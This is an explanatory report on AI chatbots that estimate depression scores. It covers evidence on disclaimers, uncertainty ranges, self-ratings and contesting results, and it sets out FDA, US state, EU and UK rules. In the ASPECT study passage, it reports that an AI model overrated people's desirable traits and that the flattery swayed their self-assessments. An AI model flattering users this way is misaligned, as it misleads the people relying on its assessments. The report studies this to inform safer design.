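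Designers also need to choose carefully what triggers a crisis response. In DISCOVER, the German trial of online depression screening, people who reported suicidal thoughts on more than half the days saw a page urging them to seek help immediately. In the sample that Sikorski and colleagues analysed, 150 people met that threshold, and another 305 fell below it because they reported such thoughts on "several days". A conversational system can ask a follow-up question as soon as someone mentions such thoughts, without waiting for a frequency rating or a total score.

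### Do warnings about AI work?

Many chatbots carry a one-line disclaimer. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested ChatGPT's disclaimer with 603 American adults. Most of them read a one-sided article by ChatGPT arguing that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some then saw the disclaimer, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, with advice to check important information. Others read a 174-word explanation before the article, describing how AI systems absorb human biases from their training data and can produce false claims.

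In a second experiment, with 620 adults, the article contained invented experts and statistics. Some participants then read a short correction explaining that the evidence was largely incorrect and outlining criticisms of the theory. The table compares each approach with giving no warning.

| | General trust in AI content | Influence of the article |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer afterwards | No significant change | No significant change |
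| Explanation beforehand | Lower | No significant change |
| Specific correction afterwards | No significant change | Lower |
| Explanation and correction | Lower | No longer detectable |

The explanation made people more wary of AI in general, but it did not significantly reduce the influence of the article they had just read. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers lacked the knowledge to find the flaws in its arguments.

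The evidence that the disclaimer doesn't affect trust is weak. Each group had only about 100 people, and the trust data were only about 1.6 times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as if it had one. The explanation also came before the article and the disclaimer after it, so timing may account for part of the difference between the two.

These results only partly apply to health scores. People know much more about their own sleep and mood than about tax policy, so a general warning might help them more. But a service can't give a specific correction with a wrong score, because it doesn't know which scores are wrong. For most people, that correction would have to come from a later assessment by a clinician.

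In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about AI health information on 500 American adults. One group saw only a generic disclaimer below sample conversations. The others first read cards that each described a risk and illustrated it with a faulty AI answer. Their average trust in AI for health information was 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 in the disclaimer group. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining how the models work made no clear difference.

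The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use AI. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how. One participant misread an example about privacy and concluded that the AI could retrieve a real person's medical records. The cards also did not change people's preference for AI over web searches for emotional companionship, so warnings may have little effect on people who confide in a chatbot for company.

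Neither study gave people scores about themselves. Lower trust is also not an improvement in itself. Suppose an AI gives 80 people a correct score and 20 a wrong one, and 70% of each group accept it. If a warning reduces acceptance to 50% in both groups, 4 fewer people accept a wrong score, but 16 fewer accept a correct one. A good warning would make people question wrong scores more often than correct ones. To test whether a warning does this, researchers would need to compare people's reactions with an independent clinical assessment.

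### Showing uncertainty

People respond when a system reports low confidence. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that clinicians assessing breast cancer trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer when its stated confidence was low. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were less confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was low, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

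Telling people how certain an AI is does not necessarily improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged answers made people less accepting and less confident, but no more accurate. In another study it covers, people were more likely to accept recommendations with high confidence scores, but their decisions didn't improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. People might do better with a depression score, since they know things about themselves that the AI doesn't.

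For a depression score, a range is more informative than a label such as "low confidence". Even a questionnaire score varies by chance, and researchers can estimate by how much:

typical error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability).

Sikorski and colleagues use a standard deviation of 4 and a reliability of 0.84 for the PHQ-9, which give a typical error of 1.6 points. A 95% range extends about twice that far in each direction, so a score of 10 would have a range of roughly 7 to 13. In a more varied group, with a standard deviation of 6, the range would be about 5 to 15. A change between two scores is less certain than either score because both contain error. Sikorski and colleagues counted a change as reliable only if it was at least 4.4 points, so a service shouldn't tell someone they have improved because their score fell by three points.

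An AI score also needs a range that accounts for the AI's mistakes. In the HopeBot study, about 95% of the chatbot's PHQ-9 scores were within roughly four points of the person's own questionnaire score, so a chatbot score of 10 would correspond to about 6 to 14 on the questionnaire. A range based on rerunning the same model would usually be too narrow, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

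### The person's score beside the AI's

Showing people their own rating next to the AI's lets them notice a disagreement, but it can also lead them to defer to the AI. In the ConvScale study, participants rated themselves before seeing the AI's scores and still adopted the AI's score in 38 of 72 disagreements.

*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design but got a different result. OpenAI's o1 model rated the communication style of 20 employees from 90 days of their meeting transcripts and chats. The employees first rated themselves on 92 statements, then compared their scores with the AI's and read the AI's evidence. In the 215 reviews where they disagreed with the AI and reached a clear decision, they kept their own score 142 times (66%), settled on a middle position 42 times (20%) and took the AI's score 31 times (14%). These counts are approximate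 because researchers inferred the decisions from what the employees said.

Some people may have moved towards the AI's ratings because they were flattering rather than because they were accurate. The AI tended to overrate desirable traits, and on a five-point scale it rated people's preciseness 1.69 points higher than they rated it themselves. One participant, after seeing examples of their structured communication, decided they had been "a little harsh" on themselves.

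Asking people to rate themselves before they see an AI's result gives them a position to defend, but doesn't fully protect them from being swayed. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people chose a diagnosis for fictional patients and then heard a scripted AI recommendation. They changed their answer in 45.7% of trials when the recommendation differed from theirs and 1.2% when it matched. A matching recommendation also made them more confident, which is dangerous when both answers are wrong. For example, if someone plays down their symptoms in both a questionnaire and a conversation, the two low scores look like independent evidence, although they rest on the same incomplete account.

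A self-rating probably protects confident people best. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation. For example, if half of one group adopted the AI's recommendation, about 37% of a group one point more confident would do so. People with depression who doubt their own judgement might therefore benefit least from a self-rating.

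A service could instead withhold the score and recommend an assessment. This avoids false precision and gives the person no score to drift towards, but it hides how close they were to the cut-off and makes the result harder to challenge. Someone with a borderline score might get the same message as someone with severe symptoms.

For a tested tool, the best compromise is probably to ask people to rate themselves first, then show them a range and the evidence for it. No study has compared this approach with the alternatives for depression scores. A trial could randomly vary whether people rate themselves before or after seeing the AI's result, and whether they see a number, a range or only a recommendation. For an untested tool, a range would be guesswork, so it is better to withhold the number.

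### Correcting and contesting a result

People should see the passages that raised or lowered their score and be told clearly what information was missing. When Shang and colleagues' system found no examples of a behaviour, it assigned a rating that implied the behaviour was absent. Some participants took the resulting low score for anger at work as an accurate description of themselves. In a depression assessment, the same design could produce a reassuring result because a topic never came up.

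People need separate ways to correct a fact and to dispute a judgement. A person who was describing their mother's insomnia, not their own, should be able to mark the error and have the conversation rescored. Someone who accepts the facts but disagrees with the score should be able to record their own rating and ask for a human review. The service should keep both scores, because the person may be right about their feelings or may want to hide a serious problem.

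*First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry* examines cases where a person rejects a machine's conclusion about them, and links these to epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone as a source of knowledge. A clinic would risk this if it treated a patient's objection as a symptom of the illness the AI had inferred.

### A sample result message

Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives someone a PHQ-9 score of 10, exactly at the usual cut-off. The clinic could send this message:

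> An AI system estimated your depression symptoms over the past two weeks from today's conversation. Your score was 10 out of 27, the level at which we recommend a fuller assessment. If you had filled in the standard questionnaire, your score would probably have been between 6 and 14. This is not a diagnosis. About half of people who score 10 to 14 have some form of depression. Your score is based mainly on what you said about poor sleep and tiredness. You can read and correct those statements here. If you feel better or worse than this result suggests, please tell us. You can book an assessment with one of our clinicians here. If you are thinking about ending your life, please call the crisis line below now.

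The opening sentence makes clear that the result comes from an AI, not a clinician, and covers only two weeks. The score and its meaning come next, so the person can see that they only just reached the cut-off and can give a doctor the exact figure. The range, taken from the HopeBot results, shows that the questionnaire might have put them on either side of the cut-off.

The statement "This is not a diagnosis" should come with a figure showing how many people with similar scores have the condition. Without that figure, it is another generic disclaimer. In the study that introduced the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, 25 of the 48 primary care patients who scored 10 to 14 had a depressive disorder. A clinic should replace that figure and the score range with results from its own patients, since both depend on who is being assessed.

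The sentence about sleep and tiredness gives the person something specific to check. A new parent, for example, could explain that the baby keeps them awake. The next sentence invites the person to disagree whether the result seems too bad or too good, because a result that seems too good can also be upsetting. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) reports that when smartwatch data suggested people were doing better than they felt, some felt better, but a few felt that the device had invalidated their negative emotions.

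The booking link gives people a definite next step, but it may not be enough. In DISCOVER, the feedback included an appointment link but did not significantly increase people's use of health services. Of the 744 people who opened the feedback, 464 downloaded a copy and 248 clicked on at least one link or pop-up. A clinic could also follow up by phone. The message includes the crisis line whatever the score, because someone with a low or borderline score may still have suicidal thoughts. Anyone who mentioned such thoughts during the conversation should have received help before getting this message.

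### Extra duties in research

Researchers should have an ethics committee review the study before it starts, including what participants will be told and when. Telling participants everything at the start can spoil an experiment. DISCOVER's organisers advertised a study of "stress and psychological well-being" and told people that some would receive feedback on some of their answers, but did not explicitly say they were evaluating depression screening. An ethics committee approved the study.

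The plan for suicidal disclosures should name a trained person who will respond, set a time limit for responding, and cover nights and weekends. Researchers should test it with staged messages before recruiting anyone. An experimental AI's judgement shouldn't be the only trigger for a response, because the study may be meant to measure how often that judgement is wrong. A direct question about suicidal thoughts, with a fixed rule for responding, is a check that doesn't depend on the AI.

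Whether to give participants their individual results is harder to decide. Surveys consistently find that participants want them. Shen and colleagues convened an expert group to address this question for digital phenotyping, and Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics calls the resulting framework the first guidance of its kind in psychiatry. The group asks researchers to consider whether a tool measures its inputs accurately, whether the result corresponds to a real condition, and whether the person can do anything useful with it. It advises more caution when no human has checked a machine's output. Researchers should choose a policy before the study begins and review it at least once a year.

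By those criteria, researchers should normally withhold scores from an unvalidated depression chatbot. They could still return a participant's PHQ-9 result, which has known error rates, and contact anyone who appears to be in danger. The consent form should explain this policy. Experts interviewed for *Ethical Development of Digital Phenotyping Tools for Mental Health Applications* also wanted patients to know in advance what types of results to expect, but generally made no further recommendations about returning them, because the details depend on how a tool is used. Only two of the 24 experts were included for their lived experience.

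The 2017 version of the American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to take reasonable steps to ensure that someone explains test results to the person tested, even when an automated service did the scoring. The code also forbids deceiving participants about research likely to cause severe emotional distress. Where it allows deception, researchers must explain it to participants by the end of data collection and let them withdraw their data.

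A study that deliberately gives people false depression scores would therefore be hard to justify. Even with a milder trait, a vague debriefing may not undo the effect. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, people who read only the correction still relied somewhat on the misleading article. The article's influence became undetectable only among people who had also read the explanation of how AI misleads. They read it before the article, though, and a study that uses deception usually can't give that warning first.

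A debriefing should tell each person which score was false, how the researchers chose it and why it reveals nothing about them. In their debriefing, Zhou and colleagues explained the experiment, gave every participant the full information about AI risks, warned that no professional had validated the sample conversations, and listed sources of reliable information and support. Researchers who gave false feedback should also ask participants to rate themselves again, right after the debriefing and some weeks later, and follow up with anyone whose self-rating is still closer to the false score.

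## What do laws and regulators require?

The legal status of a conversational assessment depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. For example, a chatbot might ask about the past two weeks and estimate a PHQ-9 depression score. In the United States, the same software could be a medical device that needs authorisation, a wellness product that the regulator leaves alone, or a general assistant that can do this, among many other things, if a user asks.

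American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration infers that intention from the company's statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it, according to the agency's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). A small-print disclaimer such as "this is not a diagnosis" therefore shouldn't by itself keep software from counting as a medical device if the advertising promises to reveal whether you are depressed.

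| What the company offers | Likely status under FDA policy |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that tells members of the public they probably have depression | Medical device |
| A tool that gives a doctor possible explanations for typed symptoms, with the evidence for each | May fall outside the device rules |
| A chatbot that tracks sleep and suggests breathing exercises, with no claim about illness | Wellness product |
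| A general assistant that estimates a PHQ-9 score on request | Unclear, because the company may never have promoted that use |

### The wellness and decision-support exemptions

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance from January, covers low-risk products that help with matters such as stress, sleep or self-esteem. It does not cover a product if the company claims it helps treat an anxiety disorder. But a company may claim that tracking sleep and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety".

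The guidance also excludes products that refer to diagnostic thresholds or are aimed at screening. These exclusions follow a passage on sensors that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, so a chatbot company could argue that they apply only to sensors. That argument would not help our chatbot much, because estimating a PHQ-9 score and comparing it with a cut-off of 10 is depression screening in the ordinary sense.

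The company could instead hide the score and suggest seeing a professional. In the same passage, the FDA allows such suggestions if they don't name a condition or call the result abnormal. The software might still be making the same judgement, and the FDA acknowledges in the guidance that wellness status is not evidence of its quality.

Software for clinicians can also avoid being classed as a device if it meets four conditions in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, support a professional's decision without replacing it, and let the professional check the basis for each recommendation. Software that makes recommendations to patients or carers is a device.

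A version of our chatbot that reads typed answers, offers a doctor several explanations and quotes the passages behind each could meet all four conditions for the exemption. If it also analysed the patient's voice, it would probably fail the first condition. If it predicted whether someone was in immediate danger, it would fail the last, because the FDA considers that clinicians have too little time to check an urgent recommendation. The exemption relies on clinicians being able to review the evidence, but this is limited protection because experiments show that they often follow wrong advice anyway.

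Some software meets the definition of a device but poses so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules. One example is an app that offers a coping "skill of the day" to people with a psychiatric diagnosis. There are many regulatory categories, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes working out a product's status as a challenge for developers.

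### Has the FDA authorised any AI for mental health?

The FDA stated in its November 2025 briefing that it had authorised over 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them "for mental health uses". But the briefing also counts autism as a mental illness and lists autism diagnosis aids among digital mental health diagnostics. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023) already included two such aids, one from Cognoa, authorised in 2021, and the EarliPoint System, authorised in 2022.

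Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, counted six autism aids on the September 2026 list, five of which predated the briefing. Moen writes for veisund, which sells a mental health app, but FDA's records support the main point. Its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the newest of the six as cleared on 5 March 2026.

By the briefing's own definition, the statement that no AI device had authorisation for mental health was wrong. The FDA may have classed the autism aids as neurological, since its neurology panel reviewed all six, but the briefing doesn't explain this. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) correctly makes the narrower claim that none of the authorised devices used generative AI for a mental health condition. The autism aids are not chatbots; EarliPoint, for instance, analyses where a child looks.

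In September 2026, FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 authorisations and still included no generative AI product for a mental health condition, according to Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026). The list is incomplete, however. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the agency finds entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so it could miss a device with a vague summary.

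### What authorisation involves

The autism aids show what the FDA demands of diagnostic software. Its order in the Federal Register (2022) identifies harm from both kinds of error. A false positive can lead to the wrong treatment and delay the diagnosis of another condition, while a false negative delays the right diagnosis and treatment. Manufacturers must therefore:

- measure sensitivity, specificity and predictive values against a reference method of diagnosis;
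- show that the intended users can operate the device safely;
- explain on the label how they chose the cut-offs;
- state that nobody should use the device as a stand-alone diagnostic.

The aids were also available only on prescription when the FDA created the category.

Good accuracy figures on a device's label can mislead if they exclude patients who got no result. Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, which reproduces the FDA's record, gives a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 79% in a study of 425 children. But the device gave no result for 68% of them, as Moen points out, so the figures describe only about 136 children. Together with the reported predictive values, they imply that roughly 65 of the 136 had autism, and that the device missed about one of those 65 and wrongly flagged about 15 of the other children.

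Its positive predictive value was 81%, largely because almost half of the children with a result had autism. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a group where 10% have autism, only about 34% of positive results would be correct. Anyone reading the label needs to know which children the study included and how many got no result.

No depression-scoring chatbot can serve as a precedent, so ours would probably need a "De Novo" classification, the FDA's route for new types of device with low to moderate risk. Later products could use the lighter 510(k) route by showing that they were substantially equivalent to the first. At the advisory committee's public hearing, Kintsugi, which screens for depression and anxiety from people's voices, said it was preparing a De Novo application. Diana Zuckerman of the research organisation NCHR objected to any use of the 510(k) route for mental health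 AI and called for randomised trials.

Updates are particularly difficult to regulate, because evidence about one version of a model may be of little use in judging the next. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes, including limits on automatic updates and a method for tracking performance. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor products that change constantly. Another speaker, Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen, wanted developers to deal with the problem before authorisation.

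### What the FDA's advisers said

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider several hypothetical products for depression. The first was an AI therapy that doctors would prescribe to adults who already had a diagnosis. The committee saw benefits in wider access and shorter waits, but wanted monitoring after launch and trials that measured how often the product missed danger signs.

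The next products would be available without a prescription, and the committee considered them all much riskier. For people who already had a diagnosis, it would consider only mild cases. The product closest to our chatbot would diagnose and treat depression in people who had never seen a clinician. The committee objected that a diagnosis requires ruling out other conditions, judging severity and detecting suicidality, "tasks current AI systems cannot reliably perform". It wanted such a product to agree closely with clinicians, undergo extensive randomised trials, and stop or escalate when uncertain. A product covering several "sadness-related" conditions would carry the highest risk.

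That objection dates from 2025 and newer models may do better, but the request for evidence doesn't depend on the model. The request is also only advice. The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August, which Moen overlooks in reporting that the agency did nothing public after the meeting. In the paper, the FDA asks for views on assessing risk, testing products before sale and monitoring them afterwards. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent hundreds of comments. A discussion paper creates no duties, so our chatbot's developer must still work from the general device rules.

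### State laws

Several American states have acted faster. The duties and most of the penalties below come from *red flags in a mental-health chatbot* (Moen, 2026) and reflect the laws as of 25 October 2026. Amounts are maximums unless the table indicates otherwise.

| State | Duty | Outside the rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only a licensed professional may conduct therapy, including therapy through AI | Peer support, religious counselling and self-help material | $10,000 per violation |
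| Nevada | An AI provider may not state or imply that its system is a therapist, doctor or similar | Self-help material that doesn't claim to provide care | $15,000 per violation |
| Tennessee | Nobody may advertise an AI system as able to act as a mental health professional | Systems without such a claim | $5,000 per violation |
| Utah | A mental health chatbot must identify itself as AI before use, after seven days away and whenever asked; its supplier may not sell what users type | Purely scripted tools, such as guided meditations | $2,500 per violation |
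| New York | A companion chatbot must identify itself at the start and every three hours, and have a crisis protocol | Customer-service and productivity tools | $15,000 per day |
| California | A companion chatbot must identify itself if people could mistake it for a human, and have a crisis protocol | Customer-service and productivity tools | Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

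Illinois law could create the most legal difficulty for our chatbot. It defines therapy to include diagnosing a person's mental health, and it bars licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, that could stop a clinic from using AI depression scores even if a psychologist checked each one. Licensed professionals may still use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling.

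Nevada and Tennessee regulate what a company claims about its chatbot. A developer could comply by calling the product a "mood questionnaire" and never mentioning therapists, however inaccurate its scores were.

The New York and California laws cover companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. A ten-minute depression screener may not qualify, so these laws might not require it to have a crisis protocol, even if it asks directly about self-harm. A careful developer would include one anyway. None of the duties in the table sets a minimum accuracy, and telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't by itself help them spot a wrong score.

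### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether software is a medical device also depends on the maker's intended purpose, and the preamble excludes general-purpose software and software for lifestyle or well-being. If a company sells our chatbot to help diagnose depression, the chatbot is a medical device. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class is higher if a decision based on the software's output could cause serious harm or death. A developer whose tool assesses suicide risk would have difficulty arguing for class IIa.

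The EU's AI Act adds duties for devices that need this independent assessment, including risk management, human oversight and suitable accuracy. The 2024 text set a start date of 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028, so developers need to check the amended timetable. The duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious, took effect on 2 August 2026.

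Since February 2025, the Act has also banned two kinds of inference. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use biometric data, such as a face or voice, to sort people by traits such as sexual orientation or political opinion. The Commission's guidelines limit the emotion ban to inferences from biometric data. An employer who estimates distress from an employee's voice could therefore break the law, but estimating it from the same words in a typed chat would not break this rule.

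Data-protection law covers much of what the AI Act leaves out. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans organisations from processing data about health, sex life or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or medical care by someone bound to secrecy. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the ban extends to data that reveal such traits indirectly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it ruled that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a company that wrongly infers from a chat that someone is gay can't use the error as a defence.

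The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies on it heavily. So if our chatbot's developer sends scores to an insurer that rejects everyone at 10 or above, the developer's scoring could count as the decision. Where the law allows automated decisions on the basis of consent or a contract, people can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

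The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it kept the GDPR in national law when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits on automated decisions but kept stricter ones for decisions based on health and other sensitive data. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, classifies mental health software by its intended purpose and function. A digital copy of a paper questionnaire is less likely to count as a medical device than a chatbot that interprets free conversation and returns a likely diagnosis.

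### A lawsuit over detected risk

Courts may define duties that legislators have not. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations or alerting anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility. It has told the court that the teenager misused ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

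The allegation matters for assessment because it concerns a risk that software is said to have detected. If courts decide that a flag creates a duty to act, companies will have a stronger reason to respond to flags, but also a reason to look for fewer risks. Whether they do so will depend largely on whether the law also penalises companies that choose not to look.

### What the rules leave uncovered

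Medical device law covers disease, so it mostly doesn't apply to AI scores for personality or prejudice. A dating service that labels someone "highly neurotic" based on a few chats doesn't need device authorisation. In Europe, the person could use data-protection law to see the label and dispute it, but nobody has to test its accuracy before the service uses it.

The largest gap in regulation is informal self-diagnosis. Suppose a woman describes her month to a general chatbot and asks whether she has ADHD, and it tells her she probably does. American and European regulators would want evidence that a product sold for that purpose worked, but they may never examine a general assistant's answer. The chair of the FDA's advisory committee opened its meeting by saying that it would not focus on widely available tools of this kind.

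Speakers at the hearing disagreed about whether to close the gap. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, which represents young people with chronic conditions, wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices because young people already rely on them for mental health support. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, argued that wellness products can remain low-risk under the existing rules, and said that Ash repeatedly tells users it can't diagnose. Zuckerman responded to this kind of argument by saying that the categories overlap, since a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

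Zuckerman's point is the stronger one for assessments, because a user can turn a wellness chat into a request for a diagnosis with a single sentence. But a rule that treated every general chatbot as a diagnostic device would be hard to enforce and could cut off people who have no other source of advice. The present arrangement also has a perverse effect, because a developer who openly offers a depression score has to pay for trials and publish the error rates, while one that doesn't offer a score can let its chatbot give the same answer untested.
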